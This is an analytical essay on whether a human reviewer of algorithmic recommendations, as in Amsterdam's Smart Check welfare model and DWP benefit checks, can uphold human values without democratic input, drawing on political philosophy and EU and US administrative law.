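# Can a human in the loop preserve human values without democratic input?

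## What the question asks: optimisers, reviewers and values

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a computer system's recommendation before it takes effect. Judges, doctors, loan officers and welfare caseworkers now make many decisions this way, and their employers often cite this as proof that no machine is in charge. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for staff to re-examine. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promised that staff would always decide the selected cases, but said that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential.

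So a person decides each case, but the people whose claims go through the model do not fully know what it checks for and had no evident part in choosing it. Whether that person keeps human values in the decision depends a good deal on what the system does, where in the process the person acts, and what "keeping values" means.

### A benefits office ranks its files

A narrow optimiser is a system that searches for the option scoring best on a stated measure, within one bounded task. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 applications a week and has the staff to investigate ten. Its options are all the possible sets of ten files. A model trained on past investigations estimates, for each file $i$, the probability $p_i$ that the file contains a serious error. If the office simply wants to catch as many errors as it can, the score of a set $S$ is

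$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

This formula is the objective function. It scores each option and so determines what counts as better. The search is trivial here, because the office only needs to rank the files by probability and take the top ten. Those ten are the recommendation. A caseworker, the reviewer in this example, then opens each file and accepts the recommendation or overrides it, perhaps because the suspicious bank transfer turns out to be a collection for a funeral.

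Most offices want more than one thing. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, write the general case as

$$F(A) = g(A) + \sum_{m} w_m\,\rho_m(A)$$

Here $A$ is a candidate algorithm and $g$ measures how well it does its main job. Each $\rho_m$ is a statistic about society that somebody cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and its weight $w_m$ is how much it counts relative to everything else. A concern missing from the formula has no effect on the ranking.

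Amsterdam built such a system, Smart Check, which used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. The city had trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations, according to reporters who obtained the model and described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check gave some applications a label meaning "worth investigating", and people then reviewed these applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved the label, a second investigated, and a third employee, from the income support department, made the final decision.

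### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Smart Check had a human in the loop because an employee had to agree before a label led to an investigation. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts and a person can stop it. Smart Check would have had a human on the loop if it had opened investigations by itself while a supervisor watched. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody is ready to intervene.

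Human Rights Watch used these distinctions in 2012 to sort weapons, and the philosopher John Danaher has since applied them to government. But usage varies. In 2019, a European Union expert group used "on the loop" to mean human involvement in design and monitoring. It defined "in the loop" as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a person may be able to intervene but never do so.

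*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, warns that many people who use the phrase "human in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. Benefits offices show why this matters. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes a process in which a high score sends a claim to a human reviewer and the department pauses payment in the meantime. The reviewer is involved before any finding of fraud but only after the pause has begun, and the pause may harm someone without savings more than the finding would.

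A formal power of approval does not guarantee much either. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar point about offices, borrowing the term "quasi-automation". If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

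### Where values get in

According to the EDPS, human judgment can enter at design, during operation and in later audits. In the benefits office, that means somebody sets the goal, somebody accepts or overrides each recommendation, and somebody reviews the results or hears an appeal.

In Amsterdam, officials set the goal and decided that fairness meant wrongful investigations should fall equally on different demographic groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, so adopting one meant giving up others. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Caseworkers could not have reached that goal by overriding Smart Check, because they decided only whether to investigate a given file.

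Reviewers still have considerable power. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that a reviewer with unlimited freedom to override can produce any pattern of decisions, whatever goal the minister or manager had in mind. They then used a standard dataset of Boston house prices to simulate a reviewer with much less freedom. They fixed the weights on two fairness concerns and looked for other weights that would have changed no more than 1% of the decisions. A wide range of weights qualified. A reviewer who may alter one decision in a hundred can therefore produce the results that someone with different priorities would have chosen. The finding also means that the choice between weights matters less where they lead to nearly the same decisions. Because the "reviewers" were themselves statistical models, the experiment measures how far a reviewer could change the results but doesn't show how real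 caseworkers would use that freedom.

The remaining chance is to look back at results, but some agencies do not. Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The DWP checked one of its models in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project obtained that analysis under freedom of information rules.

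These moments are connected. In the process the Guardian describes, the outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm, so a caseworker's judgment this year helps determine which claims look suspicious next year. The power to correct a case also differs from the power to correct the system. CDT's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a brief on AI in public benefits, describes human oversight as actual power to monitor, modify, suspend or end a system's use. An Amsterdam caseworker could let an application through, but it took the city official in charge of social affairs to end Smart Check.

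### Three things that "preserving values" could mean

Saying that a decision preserves human values can mean that the outcome fits values people already hold, that the decision rests on the values of those entitled to make it, or that people keep the ability to work out and revise their values together. These meanings are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases all three tend to hold, but in Amsterdam they did not all hold.

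An early version of Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team adjusted the training data. By early 2023, just before the trial on live applications, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, which the reporters' own analysis confirmed. Few people would object to that result. The caseworkers it was meant to relieve did worse, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. If preserving values is about outcomes, the model looked like an improvement.

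It is less clear whether the right people made the decision. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients, called on the city to drop the experiment. It argued that the scheme affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Members of the elected city council heard of the project only in the month set for the pilot, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. The officials can be defended on this point, since they worked for an elected city government and perhaps needed no further permission. They are harder to defend on the third meaning. IJmker's deeper worry was that the city had never set a policy on how it regards profiling or what it counts as bias, and that its many careful protocols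 had hidden the omission.

In the pilot, bias reappeared, this time against Dutch nationals and women, and the model was no better than caseworkers at spotting applications that deserved scrutiny. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot, as the recipients' committee had asked. Because he was answerable to elected members, the decision was arguably now in the hands of someone more entitled to make it. But the outcome stayed about the same, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose process its own analysis had found to be biased against the same two groups.

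### Deciding well and having the right to decide

The first two meanings rest on an old distinction in political philosophy. Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to bind others, and a person can decide well without it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. The same question applies to a model that finds errors more accurately than a caseworker, or to a data scientist with an excellent definition of fairness.

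In *On Bosses* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound exchange with Bryan Caplan, Estlund allows that legitimate bosses can exist and that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. Good results are a difficult answer to defend because, as Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* explains, people disagree about which results are good. If a decision binds only when it is correct, everyone who thinks it incorrect will also deny that it binds them, and after a close vote that may be nearly half the voters. The same problem arises when people disagree about how to define fairness.

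Fabienne Peter partly disagrees, arguing in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can ground legitimate authority. But Peter adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise, so people's accountability to one another still matters. On this view, it matters a good deal whether choosing a fairness measure is a technical question that experts can answer or a political one on which nobody has enough expertise. The Amsterdam case suggests that it is political, at least where competent people can defend incompatible measures.

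### Forms of democratic input

"Democratic input" can also mean authorisation, participation, deliberation or contestation. In authorisation, voters elect a council, which allows or forbids a department to use the system. Participation lets the people affected help shape the system. Amsterdam had some participation, since the Participation Council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. Deliberation is a public exchange of reasons before the decision, in which people may change their minds. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, see participation as a route to deliberation on values and trade-offs. But people can also participate without exchanging reasons, for instance by filling in a questionnaire. Contestation means bringing a challenge through an appeal, a lawsuit or a demand for records. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a Dutch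 single mother, lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked for the welfare office secretly logged a male friend's visits. She challenged this in court and won.

Authorisation, participation and deliberation mostly affect the goal, while contestation mostly affects the results. None of them puts a member of the public in the caseworker's role. So if the public had no part in setting the goal, the caseworker has to stand in for the public, and the dispute is mainly about whether a caseworker can do that.

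Democratic input does not guarantee good decisions either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting and collective choice theory to AI, concedes that a democratised process may fail to benefit society, but still treats such a process as a prerequisite for meaningful control.

This matters most for decisions that people cannot easily opt out of. A viewer can ignore a film service's suggestions, but every application for living-cost support in Amsterdam was to go through Smart Check, and an applicant with no income could hardly decline to apply. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that doing more good than harm is not enough to justify this kind of governing power. He holds that we must also ask how its holders use it and whether they have a right to it.

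The question has four main answers. The first is that a human decision-maker is enough, because a person who is free to refuse brings conscience and good sense to each case, whoever set the goal. The second is that an elected government's mandate already brings the public's values into the system, or that good results make further permission unnecessary. The third is that it is enough to measure the public's preferences and build them into the objective function. The fourth is that only democratic deliberation is enough, because people do not fully know what they value until they have debated it with one another.

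## The view that a human decision-maker is enough

People who hold this view claim that a competent person with the power to refuse can look at the case in front of them, notice what the formula leaves out and decline to do something indecent, whoever wrote the formula. Their argument does not depend on officials choosing good goals, so they consider public involvement in setting the goal welcome but not necessary. The argument predates machine learning and starts from how welfare offices, police forces and schools carry out the law.

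### Discretion on the front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges make public policy as well as carry it out. Legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but front-line workers have discretion to decide cases on their particular facts. They decide whom to arrest, whom to suspend from school and which prisoner is guilty of "silent insolence", and these decisions add up to what the agency does.

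More rules don't necessarily reduce discretion. Lipsky describes welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could apply only some of them, and police officers who saw far more offences than they could make arrests for. In both cases, workers had to choose which rules to enforce. Lipsky also doubts that managers could abolish discretion if they tried. Some situations, such as a street confrontation that may turn violent, are too complicated for a script. Others call for a response to a particular person, as when a judge considers why someone broke the law. Discretion also gives workers self-respect and leads clients to believe that workers can help them, which makes clients see the welfare state as more legitimate.

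In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) describes seeing this firsthand during eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. On his first morning, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments, and many clients had taken time off work to come. One man, with two screaming children, shouted at Zacka, who felt sympathy, then an urge to put the man in his place, and finally said, "I'm just doing my job." That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not shown up told Zacka to send over anyone without an appointment who seemed to need help. No rule defined "need", so Zacka now had some say over who saw a case manager that day.

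Zacka argues that front-line staff must be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, and that these demands conflict in ways nobody can fully resolve in advance. Rules can settle some of the conflicts, but anyone who writes a rule to settle all of them must prejudge people they have never met. An objective function has the same problem, because its weights set a single trade-off between speed and responsiveness for every applicant, whether a desperate father or someone who wants to use the photocopier. A designer can add terms for more circumstances, but only for those that somebody has foreseen.

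### Justice in the particular case

Individual justice is the idea that officials should judge people on their own circumstances and not on generalisations about people like them. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that general statements about some things, including human behaviour, cannot always be right.

A predictive model cannot provide individual justice because it gives two applicants $i$ and $j$ the same score, $p_i = p_j$, whenever their recorded features are the same, $x_i = x_j$. Two people in Amsterdam who matched on all 15 of Smart Check's facts got the same score even if one of them had missed a deadline because of a death in the family. A sixteenth fact would divide applicants into smaller groups, but the model would still give everyone in a group the same score.

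People generalise too. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) of Zacka's book describes how case managers compare each new case with familiar ones, looking for morally important similarities and differences. But a case manager can decide which differences matter after hearing the client's story, while a model's designers have to decide beforehand. This seems to me the best argument for the human reviewer, but it also means that outcomes depend on who the reviewer is. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) imagine a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and extends the student's deadlines. That is fair to the student, but another student with the same troubles and a less curious teacher would get no extension.

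Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. But they are almost as sceptical about combining algorithms with human decision-makers, because the two decide so differently that fitting them together is extremely hard. The case for human judgment therefore does not by itself justify having a human review an algorithm's output. Lipsky's welfare workers formed their own first impression of a client, whereas a caseworker in Amsterdam opened a file already labelled "worth investigating".

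### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most careful account of what a reviewer needs in order to be really in charge. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The two philosophers argue that being in the loop is not enough for such control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

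In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory and treat a machine and its operators together as one such process. They propose two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. It gave good answers but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

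Take the benefits office from the previous section, where a model flags a file because of a suspicious bank transfer. Tracking requires both of these statements to be true:

- If the money were undeclared income, the office would pursue the case.
- If the money were a collection for a funeral, the office would drop it.

The model alone fails the funeral test because it has data on the transfer but not on the reason for it. If a caseworker phones the applicant and is free to close the file, both statements can be true. A reviewer can therefore make the system responsive in a way the model alone is not, if the reviewer has time to call.

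Tracing concerns responsibility. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. The same person must understand all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, a data scientist might know that the model does badly with self-employed people but trust the caseworkers to catch its mistakes. The caseworkers might expect to answer for their decisions but assume that somebody has checked the model. Nobody there would satisfy the tracing condition, even though a human reviews every file. Better training for the caseworkers could fix this.

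The theory requires a system to track human reasons but leaves open whose. They may be those of an operator, a designer, a legislator or a policymaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. In their view, control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient. They want self-driving cars to follow the traffic rules that society has set through a public authority, not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them, so at least on the road, the values of the person at the controls should not prevail.

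### Chang's hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and putting a human in the loop only for those. Chang rejects limiting machines to advice, because no government could enforce that limit worldwide and banks already let algorithms decide who qualifies for a mortgage.

Chang defines a hard choice as one between comparable options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each option is better in some respects, as with careers in medicine and architecture.

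Suppose a council has one vacant flat and two families who need it. The Room family have spent four years in a single room. The Hospital family have waited only a year, but their child needs treatment three times a week at the hospital next door to the flat. The council's software adds up points for overcrowding, waiting time and medical need, and gives each family 80.

If the two claims were exactly equal, any small addition to one of them would settle the matter. Now let the Room family wait another month, which earns them one more point. The software recommends them by 81 to 80. Yet a thoughtful housing officer would hardly think that the extra month had decided it. So the claims were not equal before, and neither was clearly better. Numerical scores have no way to express this, because for any two numbers

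$$F(a) > F(b), \quad F(a) < F(b) \quad \text{or} \quad F(a) = F(b)$$

and changing the weights doesn't add a fourth possibility. The council could tell the software to refer any pair to an officer when the scores differ by less than some margin $\delta$, say five points. This is a crude substitute for recognising parity, since a narrow gap may also mean that the data are poor.

Chang allows a random choice, such as a coin toss, when people do not know which option is better, when the options cannot be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. But Chang argues that parity, the relation between the options in a hard choice, never permits one. Elsewhere Chang has argued that people facing a hard choice can commit themselves to one option and so create a reason for it. The officer might decide that this council keeps sick children close to their doctors, give the Hospital family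 the flat and apply the same principle next time. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that supposed cases of parity are really cases of vagueness. If they are right, Chang's own standard would allow a coin toss, and there would be less reason for the software to call the officer.

Another difficulty is that the housing officer makes a commitment that two families live with, whereas someone who chooses medicine over architecture lives with the result themselves. If the officer keeps to the commitment, it becomes council policy. Somebody also had to choose the points and the margin $\delta$, and those choices determine which families' cases an officer ever sees.

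### What European law requires of the reviewer

Lawmakers have found the idea of a human decision-maker attractive. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the European Union had embraced such a right in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and that American law was moving in the same direction, especially in criminal justice. But no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

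Article 22 of the GDPR, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

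The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can stay outside it by placing a person between the score and the decision, but only if that person really decides. The EU's Court of Justice enforced this in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, one of two judgments that Corrêa and colleagues cite as linking human intervention to fairness. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A reviewer must therefore be independent enough of the score to reach a different answer. The article doesn't specify what values should guide the reviewer's decision.

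Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Providers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is good reason to reject it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

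These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 does give the reviewer a public standard, approved by elected legislators, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This should help a caseworker who suspects that a model discriminates. It helps the housing officer much less, because giving the flat to either family would respect everyone's rights. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports the fairness it is meant to promote, in part because it has no provisions on organisation-level oversight. Some critics also doubt that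 people can do the job these laws give them.

### Whose values does the reviewer carry?

The phrase "human in the loop" can hide the fact that at least two people are involved. Tschiatschek and colleagues separate the strategic decision-maker, who adopts a system to achieve some goal for society, from the practical decision-maker, who reviews its advice. In their example, an employment service's algorithm uses facts such as age, gender and care duties to predict whether job seekers will find work, and recommends some of them for training. A minister may have adopted the algorithm to reduce unemployment, but a caseworker decides who gets the training.

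Suppose there are 100 training places, and the minister wants half of them to go to parents returning to work after years of caring for children. The algorithm recommends 50 such parents. Ten caseworkers handle ten places each, and each makes one exception, giving a parent's place to someone whose job offer depends on the certificate. Every exception is sensible and kind. But returning parents now get 40 places, a fifth fewer than the minister intended, and each caseworker has seen only one of the ten losses.

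Tschiatschek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with their housing data. When simulated reviewers corrected some of the model's decisions to match the recorded outcomes, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but a measure of racial imbalance also rose, from 6.65 to 7.99. The records already contained the imbalance that the strategic decision-maker wanted to reduce, so matching them more closely brought some of it back. The simulation illustrates how corrections can increase imbalance, but it is weaker evidence of how much this matters, because the rise is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures and both accuracy scores are close to the 50% or so expected from a coin toss.

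The strategic decision-maker can plan for such reviewers. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi)$$

where $\Pi(A)$ contains every pattern of decisions that reviewers could produce when using algorithm $A$. For each algorithm, the minister imagines the reviewers who would do most damage to the goal, and then picks the algorithm that holds up best against them. This is an odd way to treat someone whose job is to be the safeguard.

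Lipsky's book gives two examples of staff defeating a goal set from above. In one, the US Veterans Administration was not supposed to compete with private doctors, so its hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for tests and other care before an expected admission. Doctors apparently used this exception to treat people they never expected to admit. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme.

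In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule for assigning tenants to housing projects. The rule was meant to integrate the projects racially by taking the choice away from staff. Lipsky presents the case as an example of how front-line workers use existing provisions to get around reforms that limit their discretion.

The doctors and the Boston staff used the same power, each against a policy that came, at least indirectly, from elected government, though most readers will probably sympathise only with the doctors. A good reviewer who is free to depart from the goal can protect people from a bad one, but a bad reviewer can just as easily use that freedom to undermine a good goal. If the minister chose the goal without consulting anyone, a caseworker who overrides it replaces one person's unauthorised priorities with another's, though the new ones may well be better.

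### Norms, training and appeal

Defenders of the human reviewer can answer that this makes caseworkers sound far freer than they are. Lipsky stresses that rules, administrators and occupational norms all shape what front-line workers do, and Zacka adds the influence of colleagues. Zacka argues that under pressure even dedicated staff drift into indifference, into enforcing rules for their own sake, or into caring so much for some clients that they neglect their other duties. An office with different temperaments can correct for this, because an enforcer and a caregiver who discuss their cases each notice things the other missed. Training helps reviewers understand the system's limits, and an applicant who still gets a bad decision can appeal, as Albine Grumböck successfully did in the Dutch courts.

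Managers can also deal with the training places problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling reviewers what the system is for, setting clear limits on their role, examining the reasons for frequent overrides, and showing reviewers running totals of everyone's decisions. With a running total, the ten caseworkers would have noticed the parents' share falling towards 40 and could have saved their exceptions for the most urgent cases.

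This is a good answer to the charge that reviewers simply impose their private tastes, but a weaker one to the question of authority. Professional norms come largely from the profession, and Zacka accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the best way to do the job. Appeals usually test whether an official applied the policy properly to one person, and leave the policy in place.

Tighter supervision can also discourage reviewers from using their own judgment. As the EDPS notes, reviewers may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct, and experiments suggest that many defer to the machine anyway. If managers also check every override against the minister's goal, agreeing with the machine becomes even safer for reviewers. Reviewers under that much supervision apply the minister's values and few of their own, so whether the arrangement is justified depends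 on what gave the minister the right to choose the goal.

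## The view that an elected mandate or good results are enough

A caseworker who applies the minister's values and few of their own looks like a failed safeguard to anyone who trusts individual judgment, but a defender of representative government would say the caseworker is doing the job properly. Voters elected the legislators, the legislators gave the minister authority, and the minister set the goal. This chain of authority is the minister's mandate, and on this view a reviewer who brings in other values takes something away from the public.

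Other defenders care less about where the goal came from and argue that a system needs no further permission if it decides better than the people it replaces. Both arguments make the human in the loop less important. The reviewer's job under the mandate argument is to carry out the mandate, while the results argument supports having a reviewer only where one improves the results.

### Citizens choose the aims

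In a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from a problem that the economist Anthony Downs raised in 1957. One vote almost never decides an election, and learning enough about tax or trade to vote well takes a lot of work, so a self-interested citizen has no reason to do it. Christiano thinks that much of the problem remains even if citizens are not selfish, because understanding policy is full-time work and most people already have other jobs.

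Christiano answers with a division of labour. Ordinary citizens help choose the aims of policy. Scientists supply expert knowledge, politicians work out the compromises that get a law passed, and the people a law especially affects supply local knowledge. Citizens also get help from parties, newspapers, interest groups and universities, which the simplest version of Downs's model leaves out. Nobody has to understand everything, but each group must do work that lets the others do theirs. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón think this already fails in the United States, where most voters support a minimum wage and trade protection despite what the two take to be a consensus among economists against both. Christiano calls their conclusion premature.

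They complain that voters ignore experts, but with a narrow optimiser, experts seem at least as likely to overlook what voters want. For example, voters might choose a benefits system that gives claimants the benefit of the doubt, and a data team that never heard of this aim might build a model without it.

American lawyers have a similar picture of how the aims reach the officials. In *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), Richard Stewart described the traditional model of a government agency as a "transmission belt", which applies the legislature's instructions to particular cases and adds nothing of its own. Courts check that the agency stays within those instructions. If agencies work this way, they need no separate permission from the public. Stewart thought the model had broken down because legislatures often gave agencies instructions too vague to settle particular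 cases.

### Coglianese and Lehr's case for the algorithm

Some lawyers think algorithms suit delegation well because an objective function is precise. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may pass some of it to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) point out that courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the "public interest". They argue that if a goal that broad is clear enough, a goal precise enough for a computer to maximise must be too.

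Coglianese and Lehr also consider a harder objection. American courts strongly disapprove of Congress giving law-making power to private companies, and giving it to a machine might seem worse. They reply that giving it to companies is objectionable because companies have interests of their own, while an algorithm optimises whatever authorised officials tell it to. Officials also choose the options it compares, and they can reject its output or switch it off.

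Finally, they compare the algorithm to a measuring instrument. An official at the Food and Drug Administration who uses a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish has not delegated power to it. In a 2004 case, a court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local radio markets. The measurements affected how many stations one owner could hold, but the Commission still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

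The comparison works for part of the benefits office's system. The model's probability of error for each file, $p_i$, is a measurement, and investigators can check it against what they find. But somebody has to decide how high that probability must be to justify an investigation, just as somebody with a thermometer still has to decide how much spoiled fish is acceptable. They can't derive the answer from past investigations, however many there are.

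Coglianese and Lehr's argument from precision also depends on who made the goal precise. They first consider a case in which Congress knowingly authorises an algorithm and gives guidance about its objective. They then consider a case they think may be more likely, in which an agency head with ordinary legal authority decides to use an algorithm. Here Congress may have written only "public interest", and the agency turned that into a formula. The formula is intelligible, but unelected officials made it precise.

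### What regulation adds to a private loan

A bank has no mandate from voters. It chooses its own objective, usually profit, and the public's values enter as limits on how the bank may pursue it. If $\pi_i$ is the profit the bank expects from lending to applicant $i$, the bank looks for the set of borrowers $S$ that solves

$$\max_{S \in L} \; \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i$$

where $L$ contains only the selections that the law permits. Legislators determine $L$. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics, and makes them give reasons for a refusal if the applicant asks. The Act applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. So a loan officer who overrides a model's unlawful refusal is applying a public value, even though no member of the public helped to design the model.

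Legislators can also ask banks to actively serve their communities. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators assess whether banks meet the credit needs of the areas where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods.

Limits of this kind leave the bank a lot of discretion. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay, but one wants a loan so small that the bank would barely recover the cost of the paperwork. The bank is usually allowed to refuse that applicant, even though no public body has decided that small borrowers matter less. Most people accept this because a bank is not a government and a borrower can try another bank. That excuse is weaker if every bank in town buys its scores from the same company, and it doesn't apply to a benefits office, which is part of the government and has no competitors.

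### When the statute leaves the trade-off open

Vague instructions are much older than computers. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, begins with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. The Commission understood the law to let it set "reasonable" rates. But a rate that suited long-distance shippers could ruin local ones, and the word "reasonable" does not settle how much one group should lose for the other's benefit. In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that setting rates was a legislative power and that Congress had not clearly given it to the Commission. Congress did so in 1906, leaving the choice between shippers to commissioners whom voters could not remove.

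A modern benefits law might tell an office to prevent incorrect payments and treat applicants fairly. Suppose the office may investigate as many files as it thinks worthwhile. Let $c_M$ be the harm of missing an error and $c_F$ the harm of investigating someone whose file is in order. Investigating file $i$ is worthwhile if

$$p_i\,c_M > (1-p_i)\,c_F, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p_i > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

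Suppose that in one week the model gives five files a 90% chance of containing an error, 20 files a 50% chance and 75 files a 10% chance. An official who thinks a missed error is three times as bad as a needless investigation will investigate every file above 25%. Those 25 investigations will, on average, find 14.5 errors and trouble 10.5 people for nothing. An official who thinks a needless investigation is four times as bad as a missed error will investigate only files above 80%. Those five investigations will, on average, find 4.5 errors and trouble one innocent person every two weeks.

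Both officials can honestly claim to follow the law, and both use the same model. Yet each week one finds ten more errors while the other leaves ten more people alone, and the legislature never voted on that tradeoff. Possibly nobody chose it. Much standard software sets the threshold at 50% unless someone changes it, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

Coglianese and Lehr recognise this difficulty and ask who should have the power to turn a moral judgment into such a ratio, whether agencies should involve the public, and whether moral deliberation can be reduced to error rates at all. They warn that junior analysts may set an algorithm's details without realising how far the effects reach. They also expect the most significant regulatory decisions to be difficult to automate because the value judgments are too hard to specify. They mainly conclude that American law permits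 agencies to use algorithms, but they do not claim that legality settles whether a particular use is a good idea. They advise officials to listen to interested members of the public when designing a system.

Caputo sorts decisions by type and warns of "values laundering", which means presenting a choice of values as a technical one. At the benefits office, a statistician can answer the technical question of whether half the files the model scores at 50% contain errors. Discrimination law has largely settled whether the model may score people by race, which is a question of values. Nobody with a mandate has decided how many people the office may trouble for each error it finds, which is also a question of values. If the data team calls 25% the "optimal threshold" in its report, a busy minister may approve it as though it were a statistical result. The caseworkers would then apply it in good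 faith, believing it came from the legislature.

Courts and legislators could in principle catch this, but only if they understand what the agency has done. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which government needs expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* opinion told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote it, admitted during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

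In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr relied partly on that deference, though they warned that it might not last. The Court ended it in 2024. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court also overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads these decisions as attempts to make government easier to understand and to clarify who is responsible for what.

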